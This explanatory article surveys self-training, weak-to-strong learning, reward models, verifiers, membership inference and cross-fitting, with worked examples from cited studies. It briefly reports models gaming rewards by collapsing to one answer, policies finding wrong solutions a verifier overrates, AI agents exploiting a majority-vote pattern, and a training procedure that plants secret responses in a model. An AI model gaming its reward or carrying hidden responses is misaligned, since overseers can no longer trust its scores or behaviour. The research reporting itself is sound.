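Wei and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, a student trained on pseudo-labels is more accurate than the model that produced them. The basic idea is that wrong labels can be outvoted by right ones nearby. They call two examples neighbours if small changes to each, such as shifting or cropping a photograph, can make them nearly the same. The conditions are:

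- The pseudo-labels are wrong for less than a third of each class.
- Any group of examples from one class that is no larger than the largest share mislabelled in any class has a neighbourhood more than three times its own size. This is called *expansion*.
- Examples of different classes are rarely neighbours (*separation*).
- Training rewards the student for giving the same label to slightly different versions of an example (*input consistency*).

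Suppose the pseudo-labels mark 2% of all cats as dogs, and these cats lie close together in a neighbourhood that contains 12% of all cats. A student that treats neighbours alike has to give all 12% the same label. Calling them dogs contradicts the correct pseudo-labels of 10% of all cats, while calling them cats contradicts only the 2% that are wrong. The student that best fits the pseudo-labels therefore calls them all cats, which corrects the errors.

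The resulting guarantee is

$$\text{student's error} \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{pseudo-label error} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu,$$

where $\mu$ measures how often the true classes violate separation. The factor $c$ is the smaller of two numbers, the expansion factor and 1 divided by the largest share of mislabelled examples in any class. If 10% of each class is mislabelled, neighbourhoods are six times as large as the groups themselves, and $\mu$ is 0.5%, the student's error is at most $0.4 \times 10\% + 2.4 \times 0.5\% = 5.2\%$. As $c$ falls toward 3, the guaranteed improvement disappears.

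In the invented set of 1,000 new photographs from earlier, the supervisor labelled 15 of 450 ordinary cats and 40 of 50 hairless cats as dogs. These 55 mistakes are well under a third of all cats. The 15 ordinary cats may have hundreds of correctly labelled neighbours, so self-training should correct their labels. But if hairless cats look little like other cats, the 40 have only ten correctly labelled neighbours. Their neighbourhood is 1.25 times their own size, far below the factor of three. A student that treats all hairless cats alike would fit the pseudo-labels best by calling all 50 dogs. Total mistakes on cats would fall from 55 to 50, but mistakes on hairless cats would rise from 40 to 50.

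The conditions apply to the whole population of possible examples. Wei and colleagues don't expect expansion to hold within a training set, because real training photographs are too different from each other to be neighbours in this sense. They illustrated this with images that a classifier had got wrong. By searching the endless variations that an image generator can produce, they could find very similar images that the classifier got right. The closest matches in a set of 100,000 generated images were much less similar.

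A student that memorizes each pseudo-label separately gets no correction from nearby examples, because its training set has none that are near enough. A network can get this correction only if it extends each label to the unseen examples around it, which input consistency encourages. Morosini and colleagues found the opposite in ordinary training, where confidence collapses after small changes to a training image. According to the theory, noise on the student not only slows memorization but also helps create the conditions under which right labels can outweigh wrong ones.

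The guarantee also compares the student with a fixed set of pseudo-labels across the whole population. It doesn't cover a student that relabels examples it has memorized. That student agrees perfectly with the old labels on those examples, which gives no information about other examples.

Other theoretical results also assume that the first pseudo-labels are reasonably accurate. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) cites an analysis showing that a self-trained classifier can come within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible error with a number of unlabelled examples proportional to $d/\epsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of input variables. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore takes four times as many examples. The analysis assumes that the error rate of the first pseudo-labels is below a certain constant.

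### A strong student relabels its own data

In EleutherAI's tests on 21 datasets, two rounds of self-training didn't consistently improve on the performance of an 8-billion-parameter student trained on a weak supervisor's labels. Self-training looks attractive for weak-to-strong learning because a student that outperforms its supervisor could replace the supervisor's labels with better ones. In each round, the student relabelled the same transfer set, and a fresh copy of the model trained on the new labels.

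If the second student learns the first one's general rule, it will do no worse than the first, which is why the researchers had hoped that relabelling would limit the harm from copying the weak supervisor's mistakes. But the second student trains on the first student's in-sample labels, and wherever the first student has memorized a weak label, the new label repeats it. The second student could fit all these labels perfectly and still behave differently from the first on new questions.

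Memorization may not be the main reason for the result, however. The students trained for at most three passes over the data. In a related experiment, the researchers fitted simple classifiers to the strong model's internal features, then used them to relabel the same examples. One was a nearest-neighbour classifier with 50 neighbours, so each example's own weak label should have had only about 2% of the vote. Students trained on these labels still did poorly on many datasets, though a few did better than the ordinary student. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly all of the strong model's knowledge of these tasks, which would leave little for better relabelling to add. The researchers also warn that larger models may behave differently.

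They also point out that after many rounds, the student might converge on whatever rule comes most naturally to it, whether or not that rule has anything to do with the task. The weak labels are the only information about what people want, and each round of relabelling moves the student further from those labels.

### Label refinement

A strong model can also improve weak labels without training on them first. In *label refinement*, its prompt contains some questions with the weak model's answers, and it generates a new answer to each question. The new answers become the training data.

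Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, study what this can achieve. They assume that a language model's answer depends on a hidden *concept*, such as a way of approaching the task. Training a model to do what people want changes how often it uses each concept. The weak answers in the prompt help the strong model to guess which concept people have in mind, and it then answers with its own, greater ability. If $p(y \mid x,k)$ is the probability that the strong model gives answer $y$ to question $x$ under concept $k$, the refined answers follow

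$$q_{\text{refined}}(y \mid x) = \sum_k p(y \mid x,k)\,\hat{q}(k \mid x),$$

where $\hat{q}(k \mid x)$ is the probability that the model settles on concept $k$ after reading the prompt.

Suppose the model answers correctly 95% of the time when it uses the right concept and 40% of the time when it uses a wrong one. If the weak answers lead it to the right concept in 80% of cases, then $0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 84\%$ of the refined answers are correct. Refining more questions produces more answers of the same quality, so accuracy stays at 84% instead of rising to the 95% that the right concept would give.

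Somerstep and colleagues prove that this kind of error generally remains however much data there is, and that training directly on the weak labels also leaves a lasting error. They describe an idealised procedure that would reach the right answer with enough data, so the information is there, but the procedure probably isn't practical for real language models. In their test on grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from the weak models' solutions. Refined solutions were less useful than solutions written by a more capable model.

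These limits have little to do with memorization. If the prompt contains only other questions, a refined answer can't depend on the weak answer to the same question, so it is effectively out-of-sample. In another version, the model reads the weak answer to a question and corrects it. The weak answer can influence the new one directly, much as a recorded label influences an in-sample label, even without training. In both versions, the remaining error comes from misunderstanding what the weak answers were meant to show.

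### Majority votes and outside checks

A language model can produce its own training data by writing several solutions to each problem and keeping some of them. If it has no access to the correct answers, it can keep the solutions that reach the most common answer. This works when the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. Wen and colleagues' AI agents also exploited this pattern.

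Imagine 100 problems with two plausible answers each. The model gives the right answer to 70 of them in 80% of its attempts, and to the other 30 in only 20%, so its average accuracy is 62%. If it makes 15 attempts at each problem, the majority answer is almost always right on the 70 and almost always wrong on the 30. Training the model until it reproduces the majority answers therefore raises its accuracy on these problems from 62% to about 70%.

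A second round adds nothing, since all 15 attempts at each problem now give the same answer, even on the 30 problems the model gets wrong. Before the training, one in five attempts at those problems was right, and now none are. Training on the vote has made the model more accurate on average, but it has also removed the correct solutions that the model could have learned from.

An outside check would keep those solutions. It might compare the final answer with a known one, run a program on test cases, or verify a proof step by step. With 15 attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution to a hard problem is $1-0.8^{15}$, or about 96%. The model could then train on correct solutions to about 99 of the 100 problems, compared with 70 from the vote. But if the model first trains on its own votes until it always repeats them, an outside check can only reject its answers to the 30 hard problems,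 because none are correct.

Longer training on majority votes can make a model worse. If the model is rewarded whenever it agrees with the majority, it can earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every problem. Image classifiers can fail in a similar way by putting every image in one class. Arazo and colleagues added two terms to their loss to control this. One pushes the network toward confident predictions, and the other penalises it for putting too many images in the same class. With 500 true labels, making the confidence term five times as strong raised the error from 13.7% to 25.9%. When they also cut the other term to an eighth of its strength, the error reached 84.0%, close to the 90% of a network that puts every image in one class.

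The second term works because CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in each class. Nobody knows in advance how many mathematics problems in a collection should have the answer 7, so a language model that trains on its own votes has no equally simple safeguard. Testing the model on a fixed set of problems with known answers, which it never trains on, would at least reveal the collapse. Measuring agreement between its attempts would not reveal it, since agreement rises both when the model improves and when it collapses.

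Outside checks also have weaknesses. Comparing final answers lets through solutions that reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and a program can pass every test case and still be wrong. A separately trained grader is less independent than a proof checker, because it may share the model's mistakes. Even if the check is perfect, a model that works on the same problems round after round can memorize their answers and write solutions that lead to them. More and more of its solutions will then pass, although it may be no better at problems it hasn't seen.

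## How large is the difference for language-model graders and reward models?

The difference depends on how the example appeared in the grader's training. It is probably small for text that appeared once in pretraining and can be large for examples repeated in fine-tuning. It should be in between when a grader scores new answers to prompts it was trained on, but there are few measurements.

A *grader* is a language model that scores another model's answers. One type, the *verifier*, estimates whether a solution is correct. A *reward model* learns to predict which of two answers people prefer by training on their comparisons, and a *judge* is a general-purpose model that gets its grading instructions in the prompt. The grader is the supervisor, and any model that trains on its scores is the student.

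### Three kinds of exposure

A grader, like a student, may have seen a question and perhaps its answer once in pretraining. Because the grader only learned to predict that text, it may recognise the right answer, but it has not memorised a verdict on anyone's solution.

During fine-tuning, the grader trains on the question, the answer and the recorded verdict together, often more than once. When it later grades the same answer, its label is fully in-sample and can just repeat that verdict.

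**Old prompts with new answers.** Suppose a reward model has trained on a comparison of two explanations of the tides, and another model then writes a third. Nobody has labeled the third explanation, so the reward model can't have memorized its label. But the score it gives can still depend on the old label, because the new explanation shares the prompt and perhaps many phrases with the old ones. Burns and colleagues kept examples with the same question in the same half of their data for this reason.

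### Measuring exposure

*Membership inference* tests whether a model treats an example as one it trained on. Privacy researchers developed it as an attack: the attacker gets an example and access to the model, and guesses whether the example is "seen" or "new". Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define the attack's *advantage* as

$$\text{advantage} = \Pr[\text{guess "seen"} \mid \text{seen}] - \Pr[\text{guess "seen"} \mid \text{new}].$$

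Guessing at random gives an advantage of 0, and a perfect attack has an advantage of 1.

Their simplest attack needs only the model's loss on the example, provided that this loss can't exceed some maximum $B$. The attack guesses "new" with probability loss$/B$ and "seen" otherwise. It therefore guesses "seen" for a share $1-\text{(average training loss)}/B$ of the old examples and a share $1-\text{(average loss on new examples)}/B$ of the new ones. Subtracting one from the other gives

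$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{generalization gap}}{B}.$$

If a wrong label counts as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0, then $B$ is 1 and this attack's advantage equals the gap in accuracy between training examples and new ones. For example, if a grader agrees with 98% of the recorded verdicts on its training examples and 70% on new ones, the attack's advantage is 0.28. The grader's average memorization score is also 0.28.

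Better attacks also use the model's confidence, so they can succeed even if the grader is equally accurate on training examples and unseen ones. Yeom and colleagues prove that overfitting is enough to make an attack possible but isn't necessary. They describe a training procedure that plants secret responses in a model, so that anyone who knows the right queries can uncover its training examples. The model otherwise behaves almost normally and hardly overfits.

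The formula is more informative as a limit on the accuracy gap. Since the simple attack turns any gap into an advantage, the gap can't be larger than the advantage of the best possible attack. If strong attacks on a model barely beat guessing, its labels are probably about as accurate on unseen examples as on those it was trained on.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning compared

Most studies report the *AUC*, which is the probability that the attack rates a random training example as more likely "seen" than a random new one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

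Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran an expensive attack on models they had pretrained themselves. For each experiment they trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of a pool of web text. They could then check whether a model's loss on a text looked more like the losses of reference models that had trained on it or of those that hadn't. Repeating the data made the attack more successful:

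| Training | Model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, one pass | six sizes, 10 million to 1 billion parameters | 0.547 to 0.699 |
| Pretraining, all the data once | 44 million parameters | 0.620 |
| Pretraining, half the data twice | 44 million parameters | 0.744 |
| Pretraining, after the first of ten passes | 140 million parameters | 0.573 |
| Pretraining, after all ten passes | 140 million parameters | 0.797 |

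Weaker attacks are even worse at detecting text that a model saw only once in training. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tested several on the Pythia language models, using random samples of pretraining text from before and after a late point in training. None had an AUC significantly above chance on any model from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning can quickly make text easier to detect. In *Win-k* (2025), attacks on a small Pythia model became substantially more successful with each of the first two passes of fine-tuning, and only slightly more with the third.

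Timing may be another reason, besides repetition. Fine-tuning data is the last thing a model trains on, and Hayes and colleagues found that text from late in pretraining tended to be easier to detect than text from early on. An attacker may also be able to compare the fine-tuned model with its version from before fine-tuning, as the attack in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) does.

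Training on a text can also leave a detectable trace even when the model is very unlikely to reproduce the text. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack rated most likely to have been seen by the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were training texts. But the model would have needed about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of reproducing even the easiest of these. If a benchmark question appeared once in a grader's pretraining text, the grader will probably grade answers to it much as it grades others. But a popular benchmark may have been copied to many web pages, in which case the results for repeated data are the better guide.

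All these experiments measured how well a model predicts text. None measured how accurately it grades, so the AUCs can't be converted into percentage points of grading accuracy.

### A verifier that trains on its generator's old problems

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. They also introduced a way of training verifiers that had to deal with in-sample effects from the start:

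1. Fine-tune a language model, the *generator*, on the training problems and their written solutions for two passes.
2. Have it write 100 solutions to each of the same training problems, and mark a solution correct if it reaches the recorded answer.
3. Train the verifier on these marked solutions for one pass.
4. For each test problem, have the generator write 100 solutions and return the one that the verifier scores highest.

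The marks come from an answer key, so their accuracy doesn't depend on whether the generator has memorized the training problems. But memorization can make the solutions unrepresentative, because the generator then writes correct, very similar solutions to the training problems while still making many kinds of mistakes on new ones.

As an invented example, suppose that after two passes, 40% of the generator's solutions to training problems are correct, compared with 30% for new problems. After 50 passes, the figures are 98% and 30%. The 750,000 solutions in the verifier's training data would include 450,000 wrong ones after two passes, but only 15,000 after 50. A verifier that labeled every solution correct after 50 passes would be right 98% of the time in training and 30% of the time on the test.

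Cobbe and colleagues chose two passes over the training data after tracking a generator with 6 billion parameters for 100 passes. Its accuracy with one answer per test problem improved almost throughout. But the share of test problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few passes and then fell sharply. They attribute the fall to overconfidence, which makes the 100 attempts too alike. The effect should be weaker on these test problems than on problems the generator has memorized.

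The verifier trains for a single pass, but each problem appears 100 times in that pass with the same correct final answer. The verifier also trains on the original written solutions in equal proportion, so each of those appears about 100 times too. It could therefore learn to check whether a solution ends in a memorized number, which would be useless on new problems. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that this is why verifiers didn't help when there were few training problems.

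Two changes reduced the overfitting. Verifiers that judged the solution after every token eventually outperformed those that judged only the finished solution, which soon overfitted. Dropout of 20% helped the finished-solution verifiers catch up. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Without a verifier, the smaller model scored 20.6% when it wrote out its reasoning and 5.2% when it had to answer directly.

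Researchers still train verifiers this way. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) trains a verifier to decide when a model should discard an answer and try again, using two passes over four solutions to each of 2,000 GSM8K training questions. In the main GSM8K run, the verifier corrected 154 wrong answers and spoiled 20 right ones, so a verifier trained on old problems can be useful on new ones. This result doesn't show how much better it would have been if trained on solutions to problems that the generator hadn't trained on.

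### Reward models overfit quickly

A reward model gives each answer a score $r$. The probability that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ is then usually taken to be

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}.$$

This is softmax with two classes, so training can keep lowering the loss by pushing the scores apart, as with any classifier.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on comparisons of chat answers. All began to overfit after one or two passes over the data. The paper cites a 2022 finding that a reward model's loss on new comparisons can rise after a single pass. A rising loss may only mean that the model has become overconfident, but *Command A* (2025), a report on a commercial language model, describes a catastrophic collapse in performance on a second pass over the same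 data, which its developers attribute to heavy memorization. They instead trained their reward model for one pass on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, then on about 350,000 better ones.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem using three possible answers, whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. By the formula, there is a 27% chance that this single comparison favours the third answer, even though it is worse. If it does, further training raises the third answer's score without limit, because nothing else in the data contradicts it. Real preference data contains many comparisons that were made only once.

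Their remedy uses the reward model's own in-sample labels. After each pass, every recorded verdict moves toward the model's current prediction:

$$\text{new label} = (1-\beta)\cdot\text{old label} + \beta\cdot\text{prediction}$$

In the language-model experiments, $\beta$ was 0.7. If the model has learned almost nothing about a rare comparison, its prediction stays near 50%, and a recorded verdict of 100% becomes 65%, then 54.5%, then about 51%. The label gets close to 50% before the model can memorize the doubtful verdict. For common comparisons, the theory requires the model to learn much faster than the labels change, so that its predictions settle near the true preferences first. With this method, the loss on new comparisons kept falling until training ended.

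The timing probably matters a great deal. In self-training, a network that has been fitted to its own predictions repeats them with more confidence, and a reward model that had already memorized its judgments would do the same.

### The same comparisons, seen and unseen

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) provide the most direct evidence on reward models in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* For each of two preference datasets, with about 58,000 and 137,000 comparisons, they fine-tuned 25 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model on different random subsets. Each comparison was in the training data for 20 copies and held out from the other five. For each comparison, they took the average probability that the 20 copies gave the preferred answer and subtracted the average for the other five. They kept each person's comparisons together, so that no copy could learn a person's tastes in training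 and apply them to that person's held-out comparisons.

The models predicted the great majority of comparisons better after training on them, but large differences were rare, and the models predicted most comparisons well even without training on them. A reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

The large differences were mostly on comparisons in which people had a strong preference, which the reward models tended to memorize. This may seem surprising, because Feldman and Zhang found that image classifiers mostly memorize unusual or ambiguous examples. When a comparison with a strong preference was in the training data, the model was much more certain of the preferred answer. When it was held out, the strength of the preference made little difference to the model's certainty except at the extremes. In one dataset, this may be partly because the training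 objective included the strength of each preference, but the pattern also appeared in the other dataset, whose objective did not include it.

So a reward model's in-sample scores exaggerate how well it can distinguish a clearly better answer from a slightly better one. They also understate its bias towards certain writing styles. In the smaller dataset, 21 language models had written the answers, and the reward models learned to favour the styles of the more popular ones. When a less popular model had written the better answer, the reward models did moderately worse than usual on comparisons they had trained on and much worse on unseen ones. On unseen comparisons, they also relied too much on simple cues, such as length and whether the answer complied with the request.

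### Old prompts, new answers

In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of new prompts and new sources of answers separately. They trained reward models on 51,200 examples with answers from 17 language models. Each of their four test sets paired either training prompts or new prompts with answers from either the same 17 models or four others. They define over-optimization as accuracy rising on the training data and on the test set that pairs training prompts with answers from the 17 models, while stalling or falling on the other three test sets. Under this definition, accuracy on new answers to training prompts can rise along with training accuracy if the answers come from the same 17 models.

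They trace the problem to the size of the model's internal features, which grows, and varies more between answers, as training continues. A penalty that keeps the average score in each batch near zero made the reward models more robust on all four test sets.

Whether a reward model has seen the prompt before may matter less than whether it has seen the answer. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) describes reward models whose scores barely depend on the prompt. Such a model can fail when an answer from its training data appears under a different prompt, even if that prompt was also in the training data. In the tides example, it might give a high score to a well-written explanation of earthquakes.

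Changing only the answers can lower a reward model's accuracy by several points. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.69% when the researchers replaced some words in the answers with random ones. This drop is the effect of an unfamiliar kind of text, so it doesn't estimate the difference between prompts the model was trained on and new ones.

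The available data can make a direct comparison impossible for graders that follow a written rubric. *R3* (2025) notes that each example in its data has its own rubric and prompt, with no overlap between training and test. Every test is therefore on unseen material, which is good practice but provides no results on seen material for comparison.

### Do developers reuse the prompts?

After training a reward model, developers use its scores to train another language model, the *policy*. The policy answers a set of prompts and learns to write answers that score well. If the reward model was trained on the same prompts, its scores are partly in-sample.

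Hong and colleagues avoided this by training the policy on prompts they had held out from the reward model's training data. There is little evidence on what other developers do, and no published experiment seems to compare training the same policy on the prompts used to train the reward model with training it on new ones.

The effect of reuse would probably change during training. At first, the policy's answers may resemble those in the preference data, especially if an earlier version of the policy wrote them, so the reward model's memorization of the old labels could influence many scores. As the policy changes, its answers become less like the preference data. The scores are then less in-sample, but they may also be less reliable because the policy is optimized for high scores, and holding out prompts would not prevent this. Cobbe and colleagues saw this problem with their verifier. Accuracy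 rose as they chose the best of more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then fell, apparently because the search began to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

### Judges that have met the benchmark

Developers often use a strong language model to judge other models' answers to benchmark questions. If the judge was trained on those questions and their correct answers, it may grade responses to them more accurately than responses to similar new questions. Its measured accuracy would then overstate its accuracy on new questions.

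A judge that had memorized a benchmark's recorded answers could also repeat the benchmark's errors. After an earlier round of corrections to GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues had people solve problems from it again, and those people still disagreed about 1.7% of them. At that rate, about 22 of the 1,319 problems in the public test set are wrong or ambiguous. On one of these, the judge could mark a good solution as wrong and give full marks to a model that had memorized the same recorded answer.

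*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) argues that agreement between a judge and a model is not independent confirmation, because agreement alone doesn't show why they agree. Each may have worked out the answer, both may have been trained on the benchmark, or similar training may have led them to make similar decisions. Existing contamination checks can find some direct copies of benchmark questions but are worse at finding paraphrases.

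*Preference Leakage* (2025) studies a related problem, in which a judge grades a student trained on text from the judge's own model or a closely related one. It finds this leakage in a range of settings and reports that judges have difficulty detecting it. But here the judge is familiar with a style and needn't have seen any of the benchmark's answers.

There seems to be no direct test of how much a judge's accuracy changes when it has trained on the answers to the questions it grades. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a judge, each on the answers to a different half of a benchmark, and have both grade the same solutions to all the questions. Comparing an old benchmark with one written after the judge's training would be easier but misleading, because newer questions may differ in other ways. Membership inference research has had this problem. Hayes and colleagues point out that several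 attacks reached AUCs of about 0.8 when the "new" texts were more recent than the training data, but such attacks often barely beat guessing in controlled tests.

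## How can data be reused without in-sample labels?

Cross-fitting gives every example an out-of-sample label, from a supervisor trained only on other parts of the data. It takes more training than a single supervisor does, and it fails if near copies of an example end up in different parts. Cross-fitting is unnecessary when there is plenty of unlabelled data of the same kind, because one supervisor can label that data instead.

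### One split or five folds

Suppose researchers have only 10,000 labelled examples. If they split them evenly, the supervisor trains on 5,000 and labels the other 5,000, so the student learns from only half the data. An uneven split gives one model more data but leaves less for the other. For example, if the supervisor trains on 8,000 examples, 2,000 are left for the student.

Cross-fitting with five folds avoids this trade-off:

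1. Shuffle the examples and divide them into five folds of 2,000.
2. Set the first fold aside. Train a supervisor from scratch on the other 8,000 examples, then have it label the 2,000 in the first fold.
3. Do the same for each of the other folds, with a fresh supervisor each time.
4. Put the five sets of labels together and train one student on all 10,000 examples.

The cost is five training runs instead of one, and each supervisor is a little weaker than one trained on all the data. The earlier formula for least squares gives a rough idea of how much weaker. These figures are for a model with 500 coefficients and a noise variance of 1:

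| Folds | Training examples per supervisor | Total for all supervisors | Each supervisor's error against the truth at new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.111 |
| 5 | 8,000 | 40,000 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 9,000 | 90,000 | 0.059 |
| 20 | 9,500 | 190,000 | 0.056 |
| None (in-sample labels) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.053 |

Going from two folds to five removes most of the loss, and further folds add a lot of training for little benefit. Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Pocket Foundation Models*, tried three, five and ten folds on 20 datasets and found no detectable difference between the resulting students. Even five folds can require a lot of computation. Tran, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *GoiBERT*, trained five copies of a 559-million-parameter supervisor for each of their Vietnamese language tasks and described the computation required as substantial.

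"From scratch" in step 2 applies to everything that has learned from the labels. If the five supervisors share lower layers that were trained on all 10,000 labels, the labels they produce are largely in-sample, as Feldman and Zhang's shortcut showed. The held-out fold also can't be used to decide how to train. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured how such mistakes affect test AUC on 2,047 tabular datasets. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Choosing the best of ten model configurations by their test scores raised AUC by 0.040 on average, compared with choosing one at random. Using the test data to decide when to stop training raised it by 0.008. Rescaling the inputs using the whole dataset, which textbooks often warn against, made almost no difference, since it doesn't involve the labels.

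The five sets of labels come from slightly different supervisors. Any two supervisors share 6,000 of their 8,000 training examples, so they will agree on most new examples but not all. The student learns a blend of the five, which may help by averaging out their individual errors. But if one supervisor is more confident than the rest, a single confidence cut-off will keep too many labels from its fold. There is also no single supervisor to compare the student with, so the natural baseline for PGR is the average test accuracy of the five.

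### What in-sample predictions spoil elsewhere

The same problem comes up whenever one model learns from another model's predictions, and people in several fields have solved it in similar ways. The review *Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning* (2022) traces sample splitting in statistics back nearly half a century and calls the mistake that splitting prevents "double-dipping".

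In *stacking*, which Wolpert introduced in 1992, a second model learns to combine the predictions of several others. Suppose one is a nearest-neighbour classifier that is right about all its training examples and 75% of new ones, and another is a simple formula that is right about 85% of both. If the second model learns from in-sample predictions, it will rely entirely on the nearest-neighbour classifier, and the combination will be right about only 75% of new examples. Out-of-sample predictions would show that the formula is better. Tran and colleagues based their cross-fitting on this method. Roth expected stacking to inflate scores even with out-of-sample predictions, but found that the scores were, if anything, slightly too low.

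Researchers who build parsers, which work out the grammatical structure of sentences, call their version *jackknifing*. A parser's input includes a tag for each word, such as "noun" or "verb", and in practice these tags come from a program that makes mistakes. A parser trained on correct tags, or on the tagger's in-sample tags, learns to rely on them too much. *How (not) to train a dependency parser* (Agić and Schluter, 2017) compared the alternatives in 26 languages. Parsers trained on jackknifed tags linked 80.8% of words correctly, compared with 79.7% for parsers trained on correct tags.

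They also tested the parsers on sentences tagged by much worse taggers, which were right about 72% of the time:

| Tags the parser trained on | Words linked correctly |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 60.6% |
| Jackknifed, best number of folds | 64.7% |
| Jackknifed, taggers trained on a small sample (usually 5% of the data) | 68.6% |
| Tags from the same poor taggers as in the test | 75.4% |

In this case, the training tags had to be out-of-sample and also about as bad as the test tags, preferably wrong in the same way. Using five or ten folds can't achieve this, because the resulting taggers are almost as good as one trained on all the data.

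A *random forest* provides out-of-sample labels without extra training. Each tree trains on a random sample drawn with replacement, which misses about 37% of the examples. The trees that didn't train on an example can label it, and their combined prediction is called *out-of-bag*. In a forest of 500 trees, about 316 have trained on any given example. Suppose a cat is mislabeled as a dog, all 316 trees have memorized the mistake, and 30% of the other 184 also predict "dog". The whole forest gives "dog" a probability of 74%, while the out-of-bag trees give it 30%. The out-of-bag label is noisier because it comes from fewer trees.

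*Gradient boosting* builds trees in sequence, training each one to correct the errors of the earlier trees. These errors are in-sample, so they differ from the errors the model would make on new examples. Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017), in *CatBoost*, calculate the resulting bias for a model with two yes-or-no inputs, two trees and no noise in the labels. If each tree gets fresh data, the model is right on average, apart from a negligible term. If both trees use the same $n$ examples, the model underestimates the effect of the second tree's input by a fraction $1/(n-1)$. For example, it would estimate an effect of 10 as 9 with 11 examples and as 9.99 with 1,001.

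Prokhorenkova and colleagues propose a remedy called *ordered boosting*, which puts the examples in random order and calculates the error on each one with a model trained only on the examples before it. Following this procedure exactly would take as many models as there are examples, so the CatBoost software uses a version that needs less computation. They also prove that out-of-bag errors don't fully solve the problem in boosting.

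They show how leaving out one example at a time can fail. In a version with 10,000 examples, half of them positive, suppose a supervisor predicts the share of positive labels among all the other examples. That share is 4,999 out of 9,999 for a positive example and 5,000 out of 9,999 for a negative one. Each prediction reveals the example's label even though it was computed without it, because only positive examples get a prediction below one half. A second model that takes these predictions as input could classify every training example correctly without learning anything useful. The risk is much smaller with five folds, because all 2,000 examples in a fold get their predictions from the same model. It also matters less in distillation, where the student has to reproduce the predictions and doesn't receive them as input.

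Economists use cross-fitting to estimate causal effects, as in *double machine learning*. To study how a drug's dose affects blood pressure, researchers would train one model to predict each patient's dose from characteristics such as age and weight, and another to predict their blood pressure. They would then relate the errors in the blood pressure predictions to the errors in the dose predictions.

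In-sample predictions fit the labels too closely. For least squares, the in-sample error is $1-h$ times the leave-one-out error, where $h$ is the leverage. If the leverage is 0.5 in the blood pressure model and 0.1 in the dose model, a true effect of 2 appears to be $2 \times 0.5/0.9$, or about 1.1. In a simulation in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016), this kind of bias was large, and cross-fitting removed it while leaving the spread of the estimates about the same. According to *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (2017), the analyst may not notice the bias.

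Economists disagree about how often cross-fitting is necessary. *Cross-Fitting-Free Debiased Machine Learning with Multiway Dependence* (2026) objects that cross-fitting leaves less data for training each model, and argues that overfitting in the first models doesn't necessarily harm the final estimate. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) points out that cross-fitting also reveals the models' errors on unseen data without extra work.

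*Cross-prediction* applies the idea to a supervisor that labels a large amount of new data. Suppose researchers want to know what share of a million product reviews are positive, but people have labelled only 10,000. Using the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the researchers train several models, each on all but one fold of the labelled reviews, and use all of them to label the rest of the million. Suppose the models call 62% of these positive. To estimate the error in that figure, the researchers have each model label the fold it wasn't trained on. If the models call 60% of these held-out reviews positive and people called 55% positive, the models' estimate is about 5 points too high, so the researchers correct it to 57%. If they instead checked the models on their own training reviews, and the models had memorized the human labels, the error would appear to be zero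 and the estimate would stay at 62%.

### Distillation as an estimation problem

Dao and colleagues took cross-fitting from this statistical work and applied it to distillation. Ideally, a student would learn from the true class probabilities $p_0$, such as an 80% chance that a patient with certain measurements is ill. Nobody knows these probabilities, so the student trains on the supervisor's estimates $\hat{p}$. Statisticians call this a *plug-in* approach.

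Let $f_0$ be the best student that the true probabilities could produce, and $\hat{f}$ the actual one. Dao and colleagues prove a bound for a student that reuses its supervisor's training data. Without its constants and weights, it says that

$$\|\hat{f}-f_0\|^2 \lesssim \delta^2(\text{student and supervisor}) + \|\hat{p}-p_0\|^2.$$

The last term is the supervisor's error on new examples. The other term, $\delta^2$, measures how flexible the models are relative to the amount of data, or roughly how well they could fit pure noise. The supervisor's flexibility matters because it was fitted to the same examples the student learns from. A very flexible supervisor can therefore make the bound useless even if its error on new examples is low.

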